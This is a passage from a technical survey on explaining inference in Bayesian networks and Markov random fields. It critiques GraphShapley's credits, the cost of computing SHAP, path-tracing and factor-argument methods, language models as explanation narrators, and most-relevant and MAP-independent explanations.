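A depth-first search lists the coalitions. It starts at X and adds one edge at a time, skipping any edge that would close a cycle or take the subgraph past a limit on its size or its distance from X. After exploring everything that follows from an edge, it forbids that edge so that it doesn't produce the same subgraph twice. Different ways of connecting the same accounts count as separate coalitions, so a triangle has five besides X alone, two with one edge and three with two edges.

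Running belief propagation from scratch on every coalition would be slow, so GraphShapley reuses the converged messages from a smaller subgraph when it adds an edge. In Liu and colleagues' tests, running time then grew almost linearly with the number of variables searched, instead of exponentially.

Because the search leaves out cycles, the credits can't account for feedback. In the triangle where belief propagation raised X from 0.70 to 0.90, X stays at 0.70 in every coalition, so Y and Z both get zero credit, although the inflated belief depends on both.

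### Why real evidence can get negative credit

For the three accounts, adding Y to X alone changes the score by −0.866, and adding Y to X and W changes it by 0.284. Y's credit is the average of these changes, −0.29. Adding W to X alone changes the score by −0.145, and adding W to X and Y changes it by 1.005, so W's credit is 0.43.

Y is still real evidence, and the model uses it correctly. Without Y, X would have an 89% probability of being fraudulent instead of 68%. Y's credit is negative because the score measures how close a coalition comes to the final belief, and Y is very misleading without W.

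Other measures of contribution answer different questions about the same two accounts:

| Measure | Y | W |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the belief that X is fraudulent | 1.30 | 2.21 |
| Shapley value for the belief that X is fraudulent | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| Change in the log-odds that X is fraudulent | −1.35 | 2.11 |
| GraphShapley | −0.29 | 0.43 |

The second and fourth rows look almost alike only by coincidence. If we ask instead about the probability that X is honest, the ordinary Shapley values change sign, since Y raises that probability and W lowers it. GraphShapley's credits stay the same, because the distance treats the two values of X alike. A user who reads −0.29 as "Y makes X look less fraudulent" is right here only by chance, since the sign of the credit doesn't show which value of X the evidence favors.

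If Y and W had equally strong leanings in opposite directions, GraphShapley would give both zero credit, just as it would if they had no leanings. An investigator would want to distinguish an account with no evidence against it from one with strong evidence on both sides.

Liu and colleagues give an example from the Citeseer citation network in which a paper gets negative credit even though it is in the same research area as the target. They explain that this is because many of the paper's neighbours are in other areas.

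### Do the credits add up?

Y's and W's credits add up to 0.14, which is exactly how much closer the two variables bring X's belief to its final value. Liu and colleagues prove that credits do not always add up this way, and attribute this to the removal of variables and their edges. In the example below, the credits fail to add up because of the weights in the average instead.

GraphShapley gives every coalition the same weight, so it computes what game theorists call the Banzhaf value rather than the Shapley value. If X has three neighbours and no other accounts are involved, each neighbour can join four sets of the other two. The Shapley value gives the empty set and the full set a weight of 1/3 each and the two single-neighbour sets 1/6 each, whereas GraphShapley gives each of the four 1/4. The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree when there are only two players, as in the example with Y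 and W.

Suppose X has no leaning and ten neighbours, each of which doubles the odds that X is fraudulent. Together they reduce the distance by 3.46, but their ten GraphShapley credits add up to only 1.62. If GraphShapley removed the same accounts and edges but used the Shapley weights, the credits would add up to 3.46. Its formula therefore doesn't give the Shapley value for this graph, although Liu and colleagues write that it is the exact definition.

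They also prove that any variable outside the Markov blanket of X gets zero credit. The blanket is the set of variables that separates X from the rest of the graph, and in a Markov random field it consists of X's neighbours. Every account two or more edges away would therefore get zero credit.

A chain of three accounts, X₂–X₁–X, contradicts this. Suppose both tables have 0.9 for accounts that are alike and 0.1 for accounts that differ. X₂ leans 90% towards fraudulent, and the others have no leaning. X₂'s evidence raises the probability that X is fraudulent from 0.50 to 0.76, and GraphShapley's definition gives X₂ a credit of 0.29. The theorem would be correct if X₁ had been observed, since X₂ would then add no information about X. But a leaning does not fix an account's value, and the definition doesn't require the blanket to be observed.

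In this chain, X₁ has no evidence of its own but still gets a credit of 0.14, because removing it cuts X₂ off. The credits now add up to 0.43, but the total to divide is only 0.29.

We can make the credits add up by leaving the graph intact and switching the leanings on and off. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier Shapley method by Jianbo Chen and others adds up because it doesn't alter the graph. In the chain, switching leanings gives X₂ all the credit and X₁ none. This helps an investigator find where the suspicion came from, but it doesn't show which account passed it on.

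Liu and colleagues leave open whether credits can reflect an account's position in the graph and still add up. Credits can do both if we remove accounts as GraphShapley does but use the Shapley weights over sets of accounts. X₁ and X₂ then get 0.145 each, because neither affects X without the other.

### Results on nine graphs

Liu and colleagues tested the methods' rankings of variables. They set every leaning in the graph to uniform, restored the leanings of the top 25% of the explaining variables, and ran belief propagation on the whole graph. The table shows the average distance between the resulting belief and the original for some of the methods.

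| Network | Random | Sensitivity | LIME | Random trees | GraphShapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.831 | 0.729 | 1.401 | 0.218 | 0.119 |
| Citeseer | 0.495 | 0.512 | 0.921 | 0.179 | 0.078 |
| PubMed | 1.043 | 0.941 | 1.519 | 0.431 | 0.092 |
| YelpChi | 0.296 | 0.011 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.001 |
| YelpNYC | 0.297 | 0.018 | 0.692 | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| YelpZip | 0.204 | 0.012 | 0.693 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
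| BlogCatalog | 6.673 | 5.944 | – | 3.323 | 2.397 |
| Flickr | 3.695 | 2.650 | – | 2.833 | 1.622 |
| YouTube | 0.077 | 0.070 | – | 0.044 | 0.031 |

GraphShapley did best on every network. "Random trees" uses the same kind of credit but samples the coalitions at random instead of searching for them, so the gap between the last two columns probably reflects the benefit of the search. LIME did badly, as it did against GraphExp, and in both comparisons it had no access to the graph. Its test was also different, because LIME predicts the belief directly instead of ranking variables.

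Liu and colleagues approximated each derivative by setting one leaning to uniform and measuring the change in the belief, so the sensitivity column doesn't show how well true derivatives would do. If two accounts supply much the same evidence, removing either one may barely change the belief, and both would rank low.

The test also can't evaluate the most distinctive part of GraphShapley, the credit it gives an account for its position in the graph. The test keeps all edges in place, and an account like X₁ has no leaning to restore. Such an account therefore takes up a place in the top quarter without changing the result.

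The rankings are less useful as explanations when the graph is dense. On BlogCatalog, the average distance was still 2.4 with a quarter of the leanings restored, and a quarter of the variables that affect a target may already be too many for a person to read.

The published version, *Shapley Values and Meta-Explanations for Probabilistic Graphical Model Inference* (2020), adds four synthetic graphs and proposes "meta-explanations", which explain the Shapley values to users.

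### When exact SHAP values are out of reach

The Shapley formula requires a value for every set of inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ sets, which is over a million for 20 inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), exact computation is generally infeasible for more than 20 inputs. For some models, a faster method gives the same answer.

Marzouk and colleagues found that baseline and interventional SHAP take polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles of trees that predict a number. This holds even if the inputs follow a hidden Markov model, a graphical model in which a chain of unobserved variables generates the data. Under such a distribution, conditional SHAP, the version that respects dependencies among the inputs, is #P-hard for the same models, meaning at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. For neural networks and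 for tree ensembles that classify by vote, even baseline SHAP is intractable in general. *Verified SHAP* (2026) therefore computes guaranteed bounds on the exact values for neural networks.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied models made of many small tables that share indices. Evaluating such a model means multiplying tables and summing over the shared indices, much as in variable elimination. They proved that interventional SHAP is #P-hard if the tables can form any graph, but fast and easy to split among parallel processors if they form a chain. Applying this to neural networks whose weights and activations can only be −1 or 1, they found that SHAP is hard even with a single hidden layer, but takes polynomial time if the width of the layers is fixed, however many layers there are. Treewidth plays a similar role in graphical models.

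Even on a tree, exact credits can be much harder to compute than the belief they explain. A naive Bayes network is a tree in which one variable is the parent of all the others, and computing a belief in it takes a few multiplications for each finding. But Companeetz and colleagues cite a proof that conditional SHAP is intractable under such a distribution, even for a model that outputs just the value of one variable. For that model, v(S) is the belief in that variable given S. Each v(S) is easy to compute, but there are exponentially many to combine. Weighting every S equally, as Banzhaf values do, would not remove the problem in general. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) proves that Banzhaf values are #P-hard to compute for two standard forms of logical formula.

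Companeetz and colleagues study asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. For naive Bayes networks, this restriction makes the values computable in polynomial time whenever ordinary SHAP is tractable for the same model with independent inputs. A simplified version of Child, a standard test network, has 741 billion valid orderings, but many give the same result. Grouping these left about 2,000 cases per variable on average.

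The credits now depend on the direction of the arrows. In the example of two accounts that match with probability 0.9, an arrow from the first to the second gives the first account all 0.5 of the credit. Reversing the arrow gives the first 0.1 and the second 0.4, although both networks can represent the same distribution. Companeetz and colleagues therefore warn that using a Bayesian network as the causal graph is justified only if its arrows reflect causes.

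Dividing the log-odds instead of the probability removes some of the difficulty. In a naive Bayes network, each finding changes the log-odds of the parent variable by a fixed amount, whatever the other findings are. That amount is the finding's exact Shapley value, and computing it takes one division and one logarithm. Logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, so the interventional credit for each input is its coefficient times the difference between the input and its average. When the same model outputs a probability, it is a single sigmoid neuron, and Marzouk, Bassan and Katz note that computing SHAP is already intractable for such a neuron with binary inputs.

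## Tracing evidence along paths in a Bayesian network

A Shapley value for the positive CT scan would show how much the scan raised the probability of cancer, but not that all of its influence passes through the tumour. Several methods for Bayesian networks, some much older than LIME and SHAP, trace the influence of evidence from variable to variable to the target.

### Choosing the findings to follow

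Three systems from the 1990s measured the importance of a finding in three different ways, which Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) review in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*. INSITE, from Suermondt's 1992 thesis at Stanford, removes one finding at a time and measures how far the target's distribution moves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. BANTER, a tutoring program from 1997, enters each finding on its own and compares the result with the prior probability. Madigan, Mosurski and Almond, also in 1997, used the weight of evidence, a measure from the statistician I. J. Good:

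W = ln (P(e | h) / P(e | not h))

Here e is the new finding, h is the hypothesis, and both probabilities are conditional on the findings already entered. Adding W to the old log-odds of h gives the new log-odds.

The three measures can give completely different results. In the earlier pump and fuse example, suppose the machine has stopped and the fuse has blown. The probability of a pump failure is then back at 0.1.

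| Measure | Machine has stopped | Fuse has blown |
|---|---|---|
| INSITE, removing one finding | 0 | 0.41 |
| BANTER, entering one finding | 0.43 | 0 |
| Weight of evidence, stop entered first | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| Weight of evidence, fuse entered first | 0 | 0 |

INSITE gives no importance to the stop, although it was the only reason to suspect the pump. BANTER gives none to the fuse, although the fuse removed that suspicion. The weights of evidence show both effects, but only if the user enters the stop first. INSITE can also remove findings in groups, which would help here, but as with Shapley values, there are soon too many groups to try as findings are added.

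The systems then trace the chains that connect the important findings to the target. INSITE drops a chain if any variable on it hardly changes, and BANTER rates a chain by its least affected variable. Madigan and colleagues compare the weight of evidence that enters a variable with the weight that leaves it. In the scan network, a positive scan has a weight of 2.25 for a tumour but only 0.64 for cancer, so less than a third of the weight reaches cancer. A doctor can see why from the tables, since even knowing for certain that there is a tumour would only multiply the odds of cancer by four. This calculation requires a tree, where each finding has a single path to the target.

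### Multiplying and adding signs

A user who only wants to know whether a finding makes the target more or less likely doesn't need numbers. Henrion and Druzdzel (1990), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, asked people to think aloud about a man called Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold or be allergic to a cat. He then notices small paw prints, and later hears a small dog barking next door. Most people easily worked out that the paw prints make a cold less likely and the barking makes it more likely again, and they hardly used numbers.

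To reproduce this reasoning, Henrion and Druzdzel used signs. Variable A has a positive influence on B if

P(b | a, y) ≥ P(b | not a, y)

for every combination y of values of B's other parents. A negative influence has the opposite inequality, and 0 means no influence. Michael Wellman had introduced networks that contain such signs in place of probabilities, called qualitative probabilistic networks. Signs along a chain multiply, and signs from parallel chains add:

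| First sign | Second sign | One after the other | In parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + |
| + | − | − | ? |
| − | − | + | − |
| + | 0 | 0 | + |
| + | ? | ? | ? |

The question mark means that the direction is ambiguous.

Two causes of an observed effect need a separate rule, because there is no chain of arrows from one to the other. Henrion and Druzdzel proved that evidence for cause A makes cause B less likely exactly when

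P(c | both) × P(c | neither) < P(c | A only) × P(c | B only)

where c is the observed effect. In their network, a cold and an allergy each cause sneezing with probability 0.9, and nothing else does. The left side is 0.99 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.81, so the sign between cold and allergy is negative. The sign can also be positive. If a fire breaks out with probability 0.9 when there is both flammable material and a spark, and with probability 0.1 otherwise, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.01. After a fire, finding flammable material therefore makes a spark more likely.

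The barking now affects the probability of a cold in four steps. It makes a dog more likely (+). The dog helps explain the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely (−). The probabilities of a cat and an allergy rise or fall together, so an allergy also becomes less likely (+). That makes a cold a more likely explanation for the sneezing (−). The two negative signs cancel, so the barking raises the probability of a cold.

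In Henrion and Druzdzel's network, the chance of a cold starts at 8%, rises to 52% with the sneezing, falls to 27% with the paw prints and rises again to 45% with the barking. The signs give the correct direction of each change, but they can't show that the barking undoes only part of the effect of the paw prints.

### When signs conflict

The 1990 scheme covered only two-valued variables in networks with at most one path between any two of them. Druzdzel and Henrion's *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* later extended it to networks with many paths, using a polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm passes signs between neighbouring variables, and a variable sends new ones only when its own sign has changed. A sign can change at most twice, first from 0 to + or −, and then to a question mark, so the algorithm always stops, even on a graph with cycles where belief propagation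 might oscillate. Receiving the same positive sign twice does not affect the result, because two positive signs add up to one positive sign.

Using only signs leaves many answers ambiguous. *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* uses flu shots as an example. Suppose a shot lowers the risk of flu from 20% to 5%, flu always causes a fever, and the shot itself causes a fever in 2% of people. The shot then lowers the risk of fever from 20% to 7%. If the shot caused a fever in 30% of people instead, it would raise the risk to about 34%. Both cases have one negative path and one positive path, so combining the signs gives a question mark in both.

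Once a question mark appears, it spreads through most of the network, according to *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs*. That paper looks for the few variables involved in the conflict, so that a user doesn't have to examine every ambiguous one. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* distinguishes strong from weak influences, which can settle a conflict between a strong positive path and a weak negative one. Numerical calculation can also settle a conflict, and *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution* uses only as much of it as necessary. In the worst case, this is no easier than doing the whole calculation numerically.

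A single arrow can also be ambiguous. Opening a window warms a room on a hot day and cools it on a cold one, so the influence has no fixed sign. *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* gives such an influence a "situational" sign, which is valid only for the current state of the network. The arrow gets a plus on a hot day, and the algorithm has to revise the sign if the weather changes.

### Comparing scenarios

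In the sneezing study, more people reasoned with scenarios than with signs. Those who used scenarios imagined one or two complete stories, such as "there is no cat, and Harry sneezes because he has a cold", and judged which was more likely. Henrion and Druzdzel's program QIQ generates explanations of this kind. It lists the most probable scenarios with and without a cold, groups the rest, and describes the main differences in words and numbers.

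When Harry has only sneezed, QIQ gives a probability of 0.47 to a cold without a cat, and 0.48 to a cat and an allergy without a cold. It groups the remaining scenarios with a cold, where there is also a cat, under "other", with a probability of 0.06. QIQ gives a cold an overall probability of 0.52, slightly more likely than not, although the more probable of the two main scenarios has no cold. The result depends on the scenarios grouped under "other".

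This is an unusually close case. Given the paw prints and the barking, three scenarios account for 99% of the probability, and a user who compares them will reach the right conclusion. Unlike the original sign scheme, scenarios also work when several paths connect variables, because each scenario fixes the value of every relevant variable.

### Support graphs and the incremental method

Other researchers turned the paths into arguments, with findings as premises and the target as the conclusion. The best-known method, by Timmer and colleagues (2017), extracts a support graph, a directed part of the network that connects all the available evidence to the target through a series of inference steps. In the machine example, "it has stopped" and "the fuse is intact" would together support "the pump has failed". Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural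 Language using Factor Arguments*, object that such an argument doesn't show how much each premise or path contributes.

Kyrimi and colleagues designed their incremental method for doctors with little time. It extends INSITE and provides up to three levels of detail. The first lists the important findings and shows whether each supports the overall change. The second shows how the evidence changed the variables closest to the target, and the third shows which findings affected those variables.

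To measure a finding's impact, they remove it and compute the Hellinger distance between the target's distributions p and q before and after:

D = (1/√2) √(Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

This distance lies between 0 and 1 and also works for continuous variables, which many medical networks contain. In INSITE, the user helped set the threshold for counting a finding as important. The incremental method instead starts with a high threshold and lowers it until at least half of the findings pass.

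This rule can produce an odd explanation. In one of the paper's examples, six findings together raise a probability from 9.7% to 20%. Removing them one at a time changes the 20% to 19%, 15%, 27%, 11%, 21% or 26%. Only the three findings whose removal gives 11%, 27% and 26% pass. The last two work against the increase, so the user would see one reason for it and two against it. The finding whose removal gives 15% also supports the increase, but its impact of 0.047 falls just short of the 0.048 threshold.

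Kyrimi and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts coagulopathy, a disorder in which the blood doesn't clot properly, in the first ten minutes of hospital care. For one patient, the output gives a probability of 11%, a 14% relative increase over an average trauma patient's probability of a little under 10%. The first level of the output lists blood in the chest and a low score on a coma scale among the factors that support the increase, and a systolic blood pressure of 168 and the absence of a long bone fracture among those that don't.

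The second level has only two variables, the severity of the tissue injury and perfusion, which is the supply of oxygen to the tissues. The method keeps only unobserved variables in the target's Markov blanket that lie on an open path from an important finding. This makes the explanation short, but on a long chain it would skip every variable between the finding and the Markov blanket. Because the wording is fixed, the output also awkwardly describes the patient as having an increased "risk" of normal perfusion.

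### How factor arguments work

Sevilla and colleagues assign a numerical effect to each path or group of paths. They first redraw the network as a factor graph, which has a node for each variable and a node for each probability table. A factor argument is a part of this graph that leads from one or more findings to the target, with directed edges and no directed cycles.

Each table on the way performs one step. The premises are belief updates δ, lists of numbers that express how strongly the evidence favours each value of a variable. An observed variable has 1 for its observed value and 0 for the others. The step effect of a table φ on the next variable X is

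SE(x) = (Σ φ ∏ δ) / (Σ φ)

The sums run over the values of the table's other variables, and the product runs over the premises. The numerator resembles a message in belief propagation. Dividing by Σ φ is meant to remove what the table would imply about X without any evidence. If several steps lead to the same variable, the algorithm multiplies their effects. The result at the target variable is the argument's effect.

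For the scan, the first step multiplies the odds of a tumour by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. The second multiplies the odds of cancer by

(0.20 × 9.5 + 0.80) / (0.05 × 9.5 + 0.95) = 1.89

which takes them from 0.25 to 0.47 and the probability from 20% to 32%. This is the exact answer.

In the other direction, the step effect is wrong. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has cancer and wants the probability of a tumour. The calculation divides 0.20 by 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 for a tumour, and 0.80 by 0.80 + 0.95 = 1.75 for no tumour. The first result is 1.75 times the second, so the odds of a tumour increase by that factor. This raises the probability from 8% to 13%, but the table gives 20%. The error arises because the denominator gives equal weight to patients with and without cancer, although only 20% of patients in the model have it. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the step effect is "purely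 heuristic" and has no clear meaning in probability theory.

The strength of an argument for a particular value of the target is the logarithm of that value's effect divided by the average effect for the other values. With two values, this is the change in the log-odds. The program shows the strongest arguments first and chooses an adverb for each step according to the size of the change:

| Change in log-odds | Adverb |
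|---|---|
| Above 10 | certainly |
| 1 to 10 | strongly |
| 0.5 to 1 | moderately |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | weakly |
| Below 0.1 | tenuously |

The templates then turn the steps into sentences. In the scan example, the explanation would be that we have observed a positive scan, that this is evidence that a tumour becomes strongly more likely, and that the updated probability of a tumour is evidence that cancer becomes moderately more likely. With natural logarithms, "strongly" can mean that the odds are multiplied by anything from about 2.7 to about 22,000, and even a strong step can leave a rare disease improbable.

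The template uses "causes" for a step that follows the arrow and "is evidence that" for a step against it. This wording is reliable only if the arrows point from cause to effect. The reversed scan network, T → B → M, can represent the same distribution, but with that network the doctor would read that a positive scan causes a tumour.

When one cause explains away another, the program can use a contrastive template. Suppose a patient has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis, and the target is lung cancer. The explanation begins with what the abnormal X-ray would usually imply, then adds that the absence of tuberculosis makes cancer more certain. The program can also produce a short version with only the findings and the conclusion.

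### When two arguments belong together

If two findings support the same conclusion, the program has to present them as either two arguments or one. Sevilla and colleagues call two arguments independent if the product of their separate effects equals the effect of the combined argument.

Their example has two inputs, A and B, which are fair coin flips, and an output C that is true exactly when both inputs are true. Without evidence, the odds of C are 1:3. Learning only that A is true multiplies them by 3, to the correct value of 1:1, and learning only that B is true does the same. If we present these as separate arguments and multiply their effects, the odds become 3:1, or a probability of 75%. But C is certain if both inputs are true, so the two findings have to appear in a single argument.

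Exact independence is rare, so the program accepts a small difference. For a two-valued target, it checks whether the log-odds change from the combined argument differs from the sum of the separate changes by less than a threshold. In the example, the combined change is infinite and the separate changes add up to 2.2, so the arguments fail the test at any threshold. Two positive scans from separate machines would probably pass. Together they multiply the odds of cancer by 3.45, while multiplying their separate effects gives 1.89 × 1.89 = 3.59, a difference of only 0.04 in log-odds.

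The program lists every path from a finding to the target that doesn't repeat a node, and combines paths whose effects can't be separated. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of paths. Twenty paths have over a million possible combinations, so Sevilla and colleagues usually combine no more than two at a time, which leaves 210 cases. They then merge any pairs of arguments that still depend on each other, but this can miss interactions among three or more.

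### How accurate factor arguments are

To test the method, Sevilla and colleagues multiplied the target's prior odds by the effects of all the arguments, which gives an approximate posterior. They ran 200 random queries on each of seven standard networks with between 5 and 37 variables. The mean error in the probability ranged from 0.07 to 0.14 across the networks. The rank correlation with the reference probabilities was at least 0.92, so the method ordered the answers well from least to most probable.

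An average error of 0.14 is large for a diagnosis, since it could turn a probability of 45% into 59%. The method also tended to overestimate the effect of the evidence. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that the method is qualitatively correct, and the rank correlation supports this for the final probabilities, but the test compares nothing else. Errors in two arguments can cancel, so even an accurate final probability wouldn't show that the program had ranked the arguments correctly.

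The reference probabilities came from loopy belief propagation rather than exact inference, so the errors measure the distance from that algorithm's estimates. On networks with cycles, the distance from the exact posterior could be larger or smaller.

The error and correlation did not get visibly worse in larger networks, but the running time increased steeply with the number of variables and with treewidth. Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method for networks of around 20 variables with a treewidth of about 2. Treewidth therefore limits this method too, even though it never computes an exact posterior.

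### Language models as narrators

Templates produce repetitive text and can't answer questions, so researchers have begun to use language models to write the explanations. In *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization*, Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant they built for the French bread industry. Their network links 27 measurements, such as the stickiness of the dough and the colour of the crust, and they learned it from 287 observations. A conventional program performs the calculations, and ChatGPT-4 describes the results.

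Three modellers and one bread researcher tried the assistant. They found its answers too long and its comments on breadmaking less useful than its general explanations of the statistics. The quality of the answers also depended on details such as whether the variables had English or French names. Twitchell and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were faithful to the network.

In one of their examples, a test showed that the colour and thickness of the bread were still dependent after taking crispiness into account. The assistant interpreted this correctly, but warned that changing the process to alter the colour might unintentionally change the thickness. The test can't establish this, because two properties can be dependent because of a common cause, such as the oven temperature, without either affecting the other.

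Keppens (2026) tested accuracy more directly in *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*. In court, a likelihood ratio compares the probability of a piece of evidence if the suspect is guilty with its probability if the suspect is innocent. Keppens asked GPT-5.4 to calculate and explain these ratios for four networks with 4 to 14 variables each, and repeated each calculation 100 times.

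When the model had only the network and the observations, it was almost always right on two of the three networks. The third concerned traces transferred between a suspect and a victim, where investigators had already found the victim's traces on the suspect. The correct ratio for also finding the suspect's traces on the victim was 18, but in nearly half of the runs the model gave about 390, the ratio without the earlier finding. In a typical case, its answer included the false claim that the earlier finding made no difference once guilt or innocence was known, which made the wrong number look justified to a reader who didn't repeat the calculation.

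*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models have a broader weakness in updating probabilities. With reasoning modes switched off, models from several families and release years gave substantially wrong probabilities after only a few experiments. The study tested the models' own calculations, so it supports leaving the arithmetic to other software but doesn't show how well the models can describe a result they are given.

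Keppens tried this division of labour by adding the exact probabilities and the likelihood ratio to the prompt and telling the model not to recalculate them. The ratios were then correct in every run, but the model only had to repeat them from the prompt, so this doesn't show that its reasons were correct. Keppens examined the explanations by reading selected examples. In those for the traces, the model correctly explained that the earlier finding had already made contact between suspect and victim more likely, which weakened the new evidence.

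The fourth network shows why exact probabilities may not be enough for a good explanation. After a jury acquits a defendant, a juror learns of the defendant's previous offences. The likelihood ratio for these offences is 0.66, which favours innocence, though one might expect the opposite. The acquittal implies that there was a charge. If the defendant is guilty, hard evidence probably accounts for the charge. If the defendant is innocent, such evidence is usually missing, so previous offences are a more likely reason for the charge. Signs alone would give a question mark, because previous offences are also more common among the guilty.

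Given only the exact probabilities, GPT-5.4 typically compared the two numbers without explaining why they differed, though it gave the right reason when Keppens questioned the result. When he also supplied messages from belief propagation, it often described the explaining-away effect without further prompting. He doesn't report how often, and he didn't score repeated explanations for consistency.

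The messages can be misleading. In Keppens's smallest network, guilt affects both contact and the transfer of traces, and contact also affects transfer, so the three variables form a cycle. The exact probability of a transfer is 1.01%, but the messages give 0.39%, because they are calculated as if guilt and contact were independent. Keppens considers this accurate enough for explanation, since the difference is less than one percentage point. But 0.39% is too low by a factor of 2.6, which matters for a likelihood ratio because it is one probability divided by another.

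## Explaining by hypotheses and decision rules

A technician looking at a stopped machine wants to know what went wrong and whether to open the fuse box before replacing the pump, but may not care how a program arrived at a 53% probability that the pump has failed. Several methods answer the technician's questions without describing how the probability was computed.

### The most probable explanation

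The most probable explanation is the most likely combination of values for all the unobserved variables, given the evidence. In the machine, the pump and the fuse each fail with probability 0.1, and either fault stops it, so the probability of a stop is 0.19. A failed pump with an intact fuse has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 before we know the machine has stopped, and 0.09 / 0.19 = 0.47 after. A blown fuse with a working pump also has 0.47, and both faults together have 0.05. The first two explanations tie as the most probable, and each must include the state of both parts, even though an intact fuse doesn't help explain the stop.

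The most probable explanation includes more irrelevant details on a larger network. Derks and de Waal computed one for a patient with shortness of breath, and it included values for a visit to Asia and an X-ray as well as for bronchitis and smoking.

The way a modeller divides a variable into values can even reverse the most probable explanation. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, discuss an older example in which Mr Smith is healthy with probability 0.8. He goes hiking with probability 0.9 if he is healthy and 0.2 if he is ill; otherwise he stays at home. A healthy man survives his holiday with probability 0.99 wherever he spends it, and an ill man with probability 0.9 at home but only 0.1 on a hike. If he survives, the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking, at 76%. If the modeller replaces "hiking" with 100 equally likely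 trails, each trail gets less than 1%, and the most probable explanation becomes that he was ill and stayed at home, at 15%. In both versions, the probability that he was healthy, given that he survived, is 84%.

### The most relevant explanation

Yuan and colleagues allow an explanation to leave variables out. They score each candidate x by its generalised Bayes factor, which compares how probable the evidence e is when x is true and when it is false:

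GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

"Not x" covers every other combination of values for the variables in x. The factor measures how much the evidence changes the odds of x, and its logarithm is the weight of evidence. The most relevant explanation is the candidate with the highest score.

| Explanation of the stop | P(stop) if true | P(stop) if false | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump failed | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
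| Pump failed, fuse intact | 1 | (0.19 − 0.09) / 0.91 = 0.110 | 9.1 |
| Pump failed, fuse blown | 1 | (0.19 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 0.182 | 5.5 |

All three explanations make the stop certain. The more detailed ones score lower because "not x" then includes other ways for the machine to stop. By symmetry, a blown fuse alone also scores 10. Yuan and colleagues' method for listing several explanations would keep both single faults and drop the longer candidates, because each longer candidate contains a shorter one with a higher score.

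They also prove when adding a detail to an explanation raises its score. If we assume the pump failed, the stop is certain whatever the state of the fuse, so a blown fuse has a Bayes factor of 1, compared with 10 without that assumption. Adding the blown fuse would raise the score only if its factor exceeded 1.9, which is the prior probability that the pump works (0.9) divided by the probability that it works given the stop (0.47). The score therefore accounts for explaining away. It also gives the same explanation for both versions of Mr Smith's holiday, that he survived because he was healthy, with a score of 1.34.

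An explanation can have a high score without being probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' test cases, current flows through a circuit that should be open. The likely explanations are a defect in gate A, in both B and C, or in both B and D. "B and C are defective" has the highest score, 42.6, but a probability of only 39%. Gate A alone scores 39.4 and gate B alone about 17, although B has a 65% probability of being defective and A only 39%. A scores higher because it is a very reliable gate, so the evidence raises the odds of a defect more for A than for B. An engineer deciding which gate to test first would do better to use the ordinary probabilities.

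The circuit also shows why the search is difficult. A program that added one gate at a time would start with A and never reach B and C, because every addition to A lowers the score. GraphExp's step-by-step search has the same problem, since accounts Y and W explained the belief in X only when taken together.

### What further evidence could change

The stopped machine's pump has probably failed, but only just, and the technician may want to know whether the conclusion would survive a look at the fuse. Kwisthout (2022), in *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, turns this into a definition. Let h\* be the most probable value of the variables we want to know about, given the evidence e. This conclusion is MAP-independent of a set R of unobserved variables if

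argmax P(h, r | e) = h\* for every combination r of values of R,

where the maximum is over the possible conclusions h. In other words, nothing we could learn about R would change the conclusion.

"The pump has failed" is not MAP-independent of the fuse, because a blown fuse would bring the probability of a pump failure back to 0.1. The fuse is blown with probability 0.53, so checking it is more likely than not to overturn the conclusion. Kwisthout relates his definition to an older measure, the same-decision probability, which is the probability that further observations would not change the decision. Here it is 0.47. For yes-or-no conclusions with a threshold of one half, it equals 1 exactly when the conclusion is MAP-independent.

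Valero-Leal, Bielza and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient search for relevance explanations using MAP-independence in Bayesian networks* that a variable can matter in this sense even if the current calculation does not use it. Before anyone looks at the machine, the conclusion is that the pump works, with probability 0.9. A program could calculate this probability without the variable for whether the machine stops, but seeing the machine stop would reverse the conclusion.

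Two variables can also change a conclusion only when they are considered together. In Kwisthout's example, a hypothesis has a probability of 0.42 if B is true and 0.26 if B is false, and of 0.44 if E is true and 0.30 if E is false. All four probabilities are below 0.5, so the conclusion is "false" if we learn only B or only E. If both are true, the probability is 0.6 and the conclusion becomes "true".

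Finding such combinations can take a lot of computation. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million combinations of values, and checking each one means solving a separate MAP problem, which is already hard. Kwisthout shows that the check is feasible if there are few variables to check and few to draw conclusions about, each variable has few values, and the treewidth is small. Valero-Leal and colleagues shorten the search by proving that adding variables to a relevant set always gives another relevant set. Once a program finds that the fuse is relevant, it can skip all larger sets that contain the fuse.

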